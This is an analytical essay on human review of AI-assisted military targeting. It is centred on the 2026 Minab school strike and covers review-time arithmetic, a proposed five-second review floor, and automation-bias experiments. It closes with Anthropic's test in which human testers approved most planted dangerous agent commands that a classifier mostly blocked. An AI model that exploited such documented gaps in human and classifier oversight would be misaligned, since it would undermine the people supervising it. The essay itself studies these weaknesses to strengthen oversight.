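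On the first morning of the war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials soon said that at least 175 people had died, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN. Erfan, relying on Bloomberg, reports two missiles and more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

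President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The school stood on the same block as the navy's buildings and had once been part of the base. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still coded the school building as a military target.

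The school building was once part of the base, but The Times compared satellite images and found that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby were gone. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that it also had its own website and was active on social media.

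Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking the information that intelligence agencies send them. When a target's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping agency. The Times' sources could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the information, though the newspaper said that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

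Later leaks supplied some of the missing information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a July CNN report in which three sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to Erfan's summary, the analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, so the people choosing targets didn't have the correction.

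Erfan reports that the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Minab shows why a reviewer needs independent information. The database would only have repeated the file's military label, while a recent photograph would have shown a playground. But the leaks don't establish whether the person who approved the target had such a photograph or looked at it, or how long they spent on the file. The approval may have been a formality or a conscientious decision based on a bad file, and the children would have died in either case.

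This kind of failure can also happen without AI. The Times compares Minab to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab to two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and another that killed ten civilians in 2021 after a misidentification.

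### Did AI contribute to the Minab strike?

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system proposed the school as a target. The officials who spoke to the Times in March said that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. Albergotti's sources agreed. They believed that the compound had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time, and that the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

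Some accounts go further than this evidence. Describing Central Command's preliminary assessment, Klare writes that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". The Times' account of the preliminary findings contains no such claim, and Klare himself calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the school was among them, or that they were the same 1,000 targets the military hit.

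Bloomberg's September investigation made a more limited claim. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with the old intelligence and the staff cuts. The order for a very large attack came late in February, leaving staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, and they used Maven to get through the work. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, which is a stronger claim than the findings in the article support.

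On this account, the software contributed by making a faster pace possible and by failing to give a warning that some staff expected. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on unnamed officials describing a document the public can't read, through a newsletter hostile to the administration. In March, officials considered technology an unlikely cause. That doesn't necessarily conflict with this account, because investigators were then asking where the wrong label came from, and people can trust a program too much even when humans made every error in the data.

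Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that human reviewers have missed. The upgrade doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since Palantir may have had no obligation to include these checks. But if some staff at Central Command thought the software was checking for stale data, and Palantir thought that was the military's job, then each approval relied partly on a check that nobody was making.

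Albergotti argues that more AI might have prevented the strike, because software could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet for schools in the area. That seems right but incomplete. The changes at the site were large, but under the usual practice, targets were sent for comparison by image-recognition software only after a human reviewer noticed an anomaly, so the check couldn't help much if the reviewer noticed nothing wrong. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison at Minab.

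The full investigation could answer several of these questions. Lawmakers cited in a CNN report in Egypt Independent said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to look further into failures going back years. In May the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not formally released any findings or directly accepted blame. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

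### The September 2026 hearing and the missing records

Congress took up the wider subject on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among the concerns. It listed five witnesses:

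- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports for Military Times on a hearing whose main message was that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI informs. The witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none appeared for Central Command or Palantir. They were well placed to explain the danger, but no one on the witness list could answer for how reviewers had worked during the Iran campaign.

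Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in November that militaries are deploying these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. These are informed opinions about the risk of approval becoming a formality, but none of the officials offered a measurement.

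On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target. According to Air Force Times, 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar request days before. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026), which Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed in June, would require the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress within 60 days of enactment how the military used AI in planning, targeting, carrying out and evaluating its strikes in Iran between 28 February and 10 June.

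A report of that kind would need to include the recommendations that reviewers refused. The same 13,000 targets in the White House total could have come from 13,100 proposals, with reviewers refusing fewer than one in a hundred, or from 50,000, with reviewers refusing about three in four. For Gaza, the officers' accounts at least describe what a few reviewers did with their files, but not how often their colleagues did the same. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published how many recommendations its reviewers approved, how many they refused, or how long they took.

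## How much review does the pace of targeting allow?

Militaries rarely disclose how long their reviewers take, but a simple division gives the most time they could have had:

time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each one works) ÷ number of targets

The American target count for the first day in Iran was roughly 1,000. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target, as one Israeli officer described for Gaza, one person can clear a list of that size in less than six hours. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 person-hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts and doing nothing else.

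| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts, 1,000 targets | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts, 5,000 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 | 209 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 | 834 |

The last column comes from an unnamed official's claim to the journalist Katrina Manson. According to TechYes, the official said Maven had raised the United States' daily number of targets from under a hundred to a thousand, and language models could raise it to five thousand. The American counts from Iran are far below that.

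Giving each target half an hour of review would have taken 42 people, which is not an enormous staff for a war. RUSI described the first day's tempo as "unachievable by humans alone". That may be true of finding the targets and planning the attack, but people could have done this much review if the military had assigned enough of them. The Army cell of about 20 people that used Maven in exercises would have had just over 14 minutes per target, and would have had to fit its other work into that time too.

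Extra staff also can't help with a step that only one person may take. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 strikes in a 12-hour shift, he or she would have about 43 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on the files.

### When recommendations arrive faster than people can check them

Recommendations arrive throughout the day, and software can produce them much faster than people can read them. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes Maven as "optimised to process 1,000 targeting decisions an hour". Nobody has published how many recommendations reached reviewers in an hour, so this figure is useful only as an extreme case. If 1,000 files did arrive each hour, 40 reviewers spending 30 minutes on each file could clear only 80 of them in that time.

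If the reviewers keep to their 30 minutes, the queue grows by 920 files an hour and passes 11,000 by the end of a 12-hour shift. The files can also go out of date while they wait. A launcher may have driven away by the time someone reads about it, and a family may have moved into a building that was empty when the software flagged it.

The reviewers could keep up by cutting their time to 2.4 minutes per file. This would be hard to notice from outside, because the headquarters would still approve targets on schedule and every strike would still have a named approver.

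The headquarters could also raise the threshold for sending a file to a person, so that only 80 of every 1,000 get a review. The effect depends on what happens to the other 920. If the software discards them, the military strikes fewer targets and probably makes fewer mistakes. If it passes the highest-scoring ones straight through because they look safe, nobody individually reviews those targets, including any that were wrongly given high scores.

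Queues can form even when a headquarters has enough reviewers on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, files arrive at random and some take longer than others. The average time in hours from a file's arrival to its decision is 1 ÷ (files the reviewer can clear per hour − files arriving per hour). A reviewer who averages 30 minutes per file can clear two an hour. If one file arrives each hour, the average time to a decision is one hour. At 1.8 files an hour it is five hours, and at 1.9 it is ten. A headquarters that keeps its reviewers busy nearly all the time will therefore often have a long queue, and its reviewers will be strongly tempted to hurry.

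### What a strike count leaves out

On the first day, American forces were working from a list that Central Command had built up before the war, so the average of one target every 86 seconds (1,000 in 24 hours) doesn't show how quickly people approved them. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and CSIS thinks the original list was probably running out, while new targets took time to identify and validate.

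Airwars describes a similar drop in Lebanon in September 2024, when Israel announced that it had hit 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and 280 on a day later that week. A military that has spent months or years preparing a target list can strike very quickly at first even if it reviewed those targets slowly.

Reviewers may have had a harder job on the slower days. At 400 targets a day, the same 500 person-hours allow 75 minutes per target, but a newly found target needs more work than one that analysts and lawyers have already examined. A lower strike count therefore doesn't show that reviewers had enough time.

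Several people also work on each file before anyone orders a strike, so counting only the last approval will underestimate the total review. Adding up everyone's hours will overestimate it if the lawyer and the weaponeer both assumed that intelligence staff had checked what the building was.

One decision may also cover many targets. If a commander approves an airbase and the military counts its hangars, fuel tanks and radar as ten targets, then 1,000 targets might need only 100 decisions, and a single commander would have about seven minutes for each. Approving targets as a group may be reasonable for an airbase, but it is riskier for a compound like the one in Minab, because a reviewer can be right about the compound and wrong about one building. Nobody has reported whether the military approved that site as a group.

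### Building a file and checking that it is still true

Analysts can take months to build the file on a target, and somebody later checks that it is still true. Long preparation can't replace that check, because the facts may change after the file is finished.

In a scenario published in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, an allied intelligence team has watched a target for sixteen hours. The Australian commander, who has never met the team, has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The team's sixteen hours of work help the commander only if the file records what the team saw and what it couldn't establish. The article proposes that legal officers ask five set questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Thirty seconds would allow six seconds to ask and answer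 each question. The article also suggests a second reviewer for riskier strikes, with a fixed limit on the delay.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting who has called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and intelligence a targeter first receives are "just the start", and that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery during operations. A quick check can catch outdated imagery. A reviewer may learn more from five minutes with yesterday's photograph than from half an hour rereading a file from 2015, so more review time doesn't necessarily mean a better review.

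A guest commentary for RUSI argues for moving human judgment from the last seconds to an earlier point, when people have full information and no time pressure. This makes sense for much of the work, such as deciding whether a type of factory is a lawful target, but the later check is still needed. That check needs its own staff and time, and a headquarters in a hurry can easily skip it.

Officials bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quotes two sources as saying that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. This is better evidence about time pressure than the number of strikes, because it concerns a specific check that commanders decided not to make, but it doesn't show that they had no time to make it. Defense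 One goes further and concludes from Minab that the speed of targeting overwhelmed the military's ability to verify. But the school had carried the wrong label for years before the war, when there was far less hurry.

### What an observer would need to know

The pace of approvals can show that meaningful review was impossible. Suppose ten reviewers receive 10,000 new targets in one 12-hour shift, and each file takes at least five minutes to read. Together they can read at most 1,440 files. If they approved all 10,000 by the end of the shift, they approved at least 8,560 without reading them in full. This is true however skilled or conscientious they were, provided that nobody had reviewed the targets earlier or approved them in groups.

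Throughput can't show that meaningful review took place. Forty-two people may have had half an hour for each target but spent most of it waiting for the software to load or looking at the same mistaken label.

To make even the first kind of argument, an observer would need to know:

- how many people could approve or reject a target, how long they worked, and what other duties they had
- how many recommendations arrived each hour, including those that reviewers refused or that expired in the queue
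- how long each reviewer spent on each file, and how many targets each decision covered
- when somebody last checked each target against new information

The review times need to be for individual files, because an average can be badly misleading. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 900 targets and almost five hours on each of another 100, the average is 30 minutes.

None of these figures are public for Iran. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon, among other questions about Minab, what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern. The answer could reveal that a procedure was missing, but not whether staff had time to follow those that existed.

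### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a minimum time for human review before an autonomous lethal engagement. At least five seconds would have to pass between the machine's recommendation and the engagement, as Jacqueline Viteznik explains in the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*.

The five-second figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't build even a minimal understanding of what is around them. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. For an upper limit, the group cites research on telling friendly forces from enemies, in which identification got significantly worse when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

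Neither kind of study fits target review well. A driver has to understand the scene ahead, while a reviewer often has to compare a file with information from somewhere else. The research on position updates measured the problems old data causes, which matter a great deal for a moving vehicle but are no reason to hurry over a building. The group's own report says that operators can't process and override a recommendation when the whole engagement takes ten seconds or less, which implies that five seconds is too short. Viteznik partly accepts this when discussing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, during which an American Patriot missile battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet less than ten seconds after detecting it. She writes that a five-second floor "doesn't fix that problem" but "can make a fix possible".

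The proposal exempts defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which can stop an anti-tank missile within milliseconds. This exemption is easy to defend because any pause would defeat the purpose and the target is a projectile. Commanders could also waive the minimum pause for operational need if Congress is notified. They would probably want waivers most in fast campaigns, when reviewers are already short of time, but the notice would at least record that someone had chosen to waive it.

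In five seconds, a person can read a label and a score, and perhaps notice that the yellow box is around an ambulance, but can't open a second source or ask a lawyer a question. The five-second rule would change almost nothing for decision-support software, because one reviewer could give 1,000 targets five seconds each in under an hour and a half. The 20-second check described in Gaza would easily satisfy it. The rule also doesn't ensure that each target gets five seconds of attention. If forty recommendations appear together, all forty waiting periods run at once, and a lone reviewer has an eighth of a second for each.

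Critics can therefore object that the rule would give legal approval to a formality. After a bad strike, the military could say that the reviewer had all the time the law requires. The group answers that five seconds is "a floor, not a ceiling", that the services could set longer times, and that a delay by itself doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight. It also wants anyone who removes the human decision to have to justify doing so. This answer is reasonable for a weapon that would otherwise fire without a pause, but much weaker for reviewing target files, where the practical choice may be between 20 seconds and 30 minutes and both would comply with the rule.

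The group's report describes a second Patriot accident that shows another limit of such rules. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The order automatically triggered an engagement, and the battery fired on another friendly aircraft.

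## How do reviewers behave when the machine is usually right?

A reviewer who has half an hour for each file may still spend little of that time looking for mistakes. Psychologists studied how people supervise reliable machines long before militaries used AI to find targets. Their findings help explain why approval can become a formality without anyone intending it.

### Automation bias, complacency and rare errors

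Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can leave people without meaningful control over an AI system. Looking for evidence takes effort, so people use the machine's answer instead. A reviewer might approve a strike on a truck because the software has mislabelled it as a launcher. Psychologists call this an error of commission. People can also fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike may have made this second kind of error.

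Complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks watches the ones that go wrong and neglects the one that seems reliable. This can be sensible. If the software is wrong about one file in 200 and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who checks every file will spend about 33 hours for each mistake the software makes, while the commander waits for targets.

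Rare errors are also hard to notice even for a reviewer who is trying. In 1940s experiments prompted by the problems of radar operators, people watching for faint, infrequent signals missed more of them as the watch went on. Expectation makes errors even harder to notice. After 300 correct labels, a reviewer expects the contents of the next yellow box to match its label, and may need stronger evidence to see that they don't.

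Reviewers can do a worse job of checking software when it is more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

The military might still make fewer mistakes overall. If software is wrong about 10 percent of targets and reviewers catch half of the errors, 5 percent of its recommendations are errors that get through. If it is wrong about 1 percent and reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, 0.9 percent get through. The military makes far fewer mistakes in the second case, but almost all of the improvement comes from the software, and human approval is close to a formality.

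Telling reviewers to pay attention may not help much. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address all of them. A reminder might help someone who has fallen into the habit of agreeing, but it can't give a reviewer a second source of information.

### Simulated flights and real missiles

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. The students who had only the flight instruments did far better than those who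 also had the computer.

The computer did help, though. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA-funded report, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. With the aid, people missed some events they would otherwise have caught, because it failed to report them, but they did modestly better on everything else. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does, and in targeting one failure can kill a great many people.

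Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss an event the automation had not reported (an error of omission) or to follow its wrong instructions (an error of commission). Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. Several people may sign off on a file in a kill chain, but if they all look at the same screen, their signatures may add much less protection than you would expect from their number.

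The Patriot missile accidents of 2003, described earlier, killed three people and show similar problems in war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crew that shot down the Tornado acted on incorrect information from the machine. Psychology is only part of the explanation, because the organisation had made relying on the machine the normal procedure and the crew had only seconds to act.

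### Does knowing about AI help?

In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn also reported an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of each aircraft was hidden and they had a limit of seven or ten seconds.

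After most answers, participants received advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

People with some AI background were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz scores, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those with some background, and 16 percent for those at the top. The researchers suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more are also aware of its limits.

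These figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than mistakes. People also switched more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well during practice. A reviewer's skill at the task may therefore matter, along with their knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public group.

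Those percentages understate the problem because the AI was right in many of the trials. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

This is encouraging evidence for military training, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 percent of their practice answers correct against 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

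The cadets also switched almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, whether it was a person or an AI. In real life this would be a good habit if the claim were true, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

### Advice that people can't check

People defer much more when they have no way to check the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, but participants did not know its responses were random.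 They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but when it disagreed, they changed 58.3 percent of their identifications and reversed 61.9 percent of their decisions about whether to kill. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8 percent.

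Participants could look at the final image for as long as they wanted, but the symbol was gone, so extra time couldn't settle the question. Their position resembled that of a reviewer who has a risk score and a vague doubt but no fresh imagery, although the researchers did not intend the task to resemble real military procedures.

Some of this deference has little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

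The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets who changed their minds were not making an error. But approving a strike involves weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and the cadets' views on a similar question were easy to change. A human adviser changed them just as easily, so replacing the software with a staff officer would not necessarily make the commander's judgment more independent.

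### Reviewers who distrust the machine

The largest of these studies on military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite of automation bias. It tested how people responded to a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", or reluctance to rely on software. The reluctance was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

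*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer, with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily on a human intelligence officer's word than on the software's, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

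This seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But Shereshevsky describes a comparison between two sources of advice, and someone who trusts software less may refuse good and bad recommendations alike. The refusal test measures whether people refuse bad ones more often. An experiment also can't easily reproduce weeks of apparently correct recommendations, when complacency would be most likely to set in.

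The Israeli finding is compatible with the officers' accounts of 20-second approvals. Officers were reportedly free to adopt Lavender's lists without a thorough check, so they could have distrusted the software and approved its targets anyway. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military instructs staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions, not an individual's automation bias. Experiments on individuals can entirely miss the effect of such procedures.

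Surveys of more senior officers also give little support to the idea of blind trust. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended partly on whether the use was non-lethal, how precise the system was, and whether humans kept some control. But these are attitudes, and an officer who values human control may still skim files after reviewing dozens in a shift.

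Distrusting the machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. A reviewer who often overrules the machine is therefore not necessarily a good safeguard.

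The West Point study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the study counts keeping one's first answer as a rejection. Its 1,592 public trials are about as many as one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent), so many of the "rejections" may have come from people whose first answer was already right. The researchers note that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

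Human checks do sometimes work, for example when people have relevant knowledge that didn't come from the machine's recommendation. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning software reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In recent US Air Force tests, AI produced more attack plans than people did, and produced them faster, but some were not viable. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An officer who knows the weapon and the weather can catch that mistake.

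### What 1,053 testers approved

In 2026, Anthropic measured how people's approvals change over a long session, which none of these experiments did. It used Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, the agent pauses before many of its actions for the user to approve or refuse them. A harmful command might delete important data or send secret files to an outsider.

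Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

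The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. From Anthropic's figures, the results overlap as follows:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human reviewers caught only six of them. If both had been required to approve each command, 110 would still have got through.

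The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts. Early in a session they blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5 percent. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline is consistent with fatigue or falling vigilance. However, Anthropic does not report randomly assigning testers to longer or shorter sessions, so those who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest.

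Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The experiment is still informative because everyone faced a command that they should have refused. Ordinary usage figures can't show whether people refuse such commands. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most commands are probably safe, so a perfect reviewer might approve just as many.

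Users refuse about 3 percent of prompts in ordinary use, while participants in the refusal test refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, a difference of about 11 percentage points. After 50 prompts, the difference falls to about two points. The figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that late in a session the decision hardly depended on whether the command was dangerous.

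An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

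### Commands and plans

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for their approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People who refuse so many plans are probably willing to disagree with a machine.

When users review a plan, they compare it with what they want the software to do, which they know well. At a permission prompt, they have to judge whether one technical command is acceptable, often in the middle of other work, and its consequences may not be obvious from its text. Prompts also arrive far more often. A developer might read one plan in the morning and then approve dozens of commands that carry it out.

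However, this comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and a user can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, without noticing any danger. The figures show that people exercise more judgment over plans, but not that they would catch 39 percent of harmful ones.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their results support part of this explanation. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, and warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue.

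Asking people to decide only at a higher level has problems too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies users wrote in advance blocked less of the agent's overreach than either approving each action themselves or having an automated reviewer check it. But a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. A good plan can be carried out badly, so someone or something still has to check the individual steps.

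In targeting, a prompt such as "strike this truck?" resembles a permission request. A reviewer might exercise more judgment if the software showed why the military wanted to destroy the truck, what else it might be, and what would happen if nobody struck it. This would help only if the software had not already removed the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the system filters out competing explanations before showing the commander one "best" target. The commander can then agree or disagree, but has little to compare the target with.

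### From coding to targeting

The 13.6 percent figure can't be applied directly to military reviewers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if they approved a bad command. An officer who approves a bad strike may kill civilians and could, in principle, face prosecution, which should make officers more careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to important computer systems.

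Legal responsibility may do less than one would hope to make reviewers check the machine, though. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer mistakes, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Someone who signs a strike order is assigned responsibility for it but may not feel responsible.

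Military expertise should also help. A trained analyst can recognise a playground in an image, just as an experienced programmer can recognise a command that deletes a database. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed a danger that was visible in the prompt itself. The mistake about the Minab school was harder to find, because its file carried a military label. A reviewer could have read every word of the file and still missed the error, since finding it required looking outside the file.

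Time pressure probably makes reviewers perform worse in war. The testers' performance fell even though they were not under fire and had no commander waiting for the next target. An officer may be alert for the first few strikes of a campaign, when the stakes feel enormous, and less alert after several days of long shifts. No public study has tested this by following serving officers through hundreds of real or realistic approvals.

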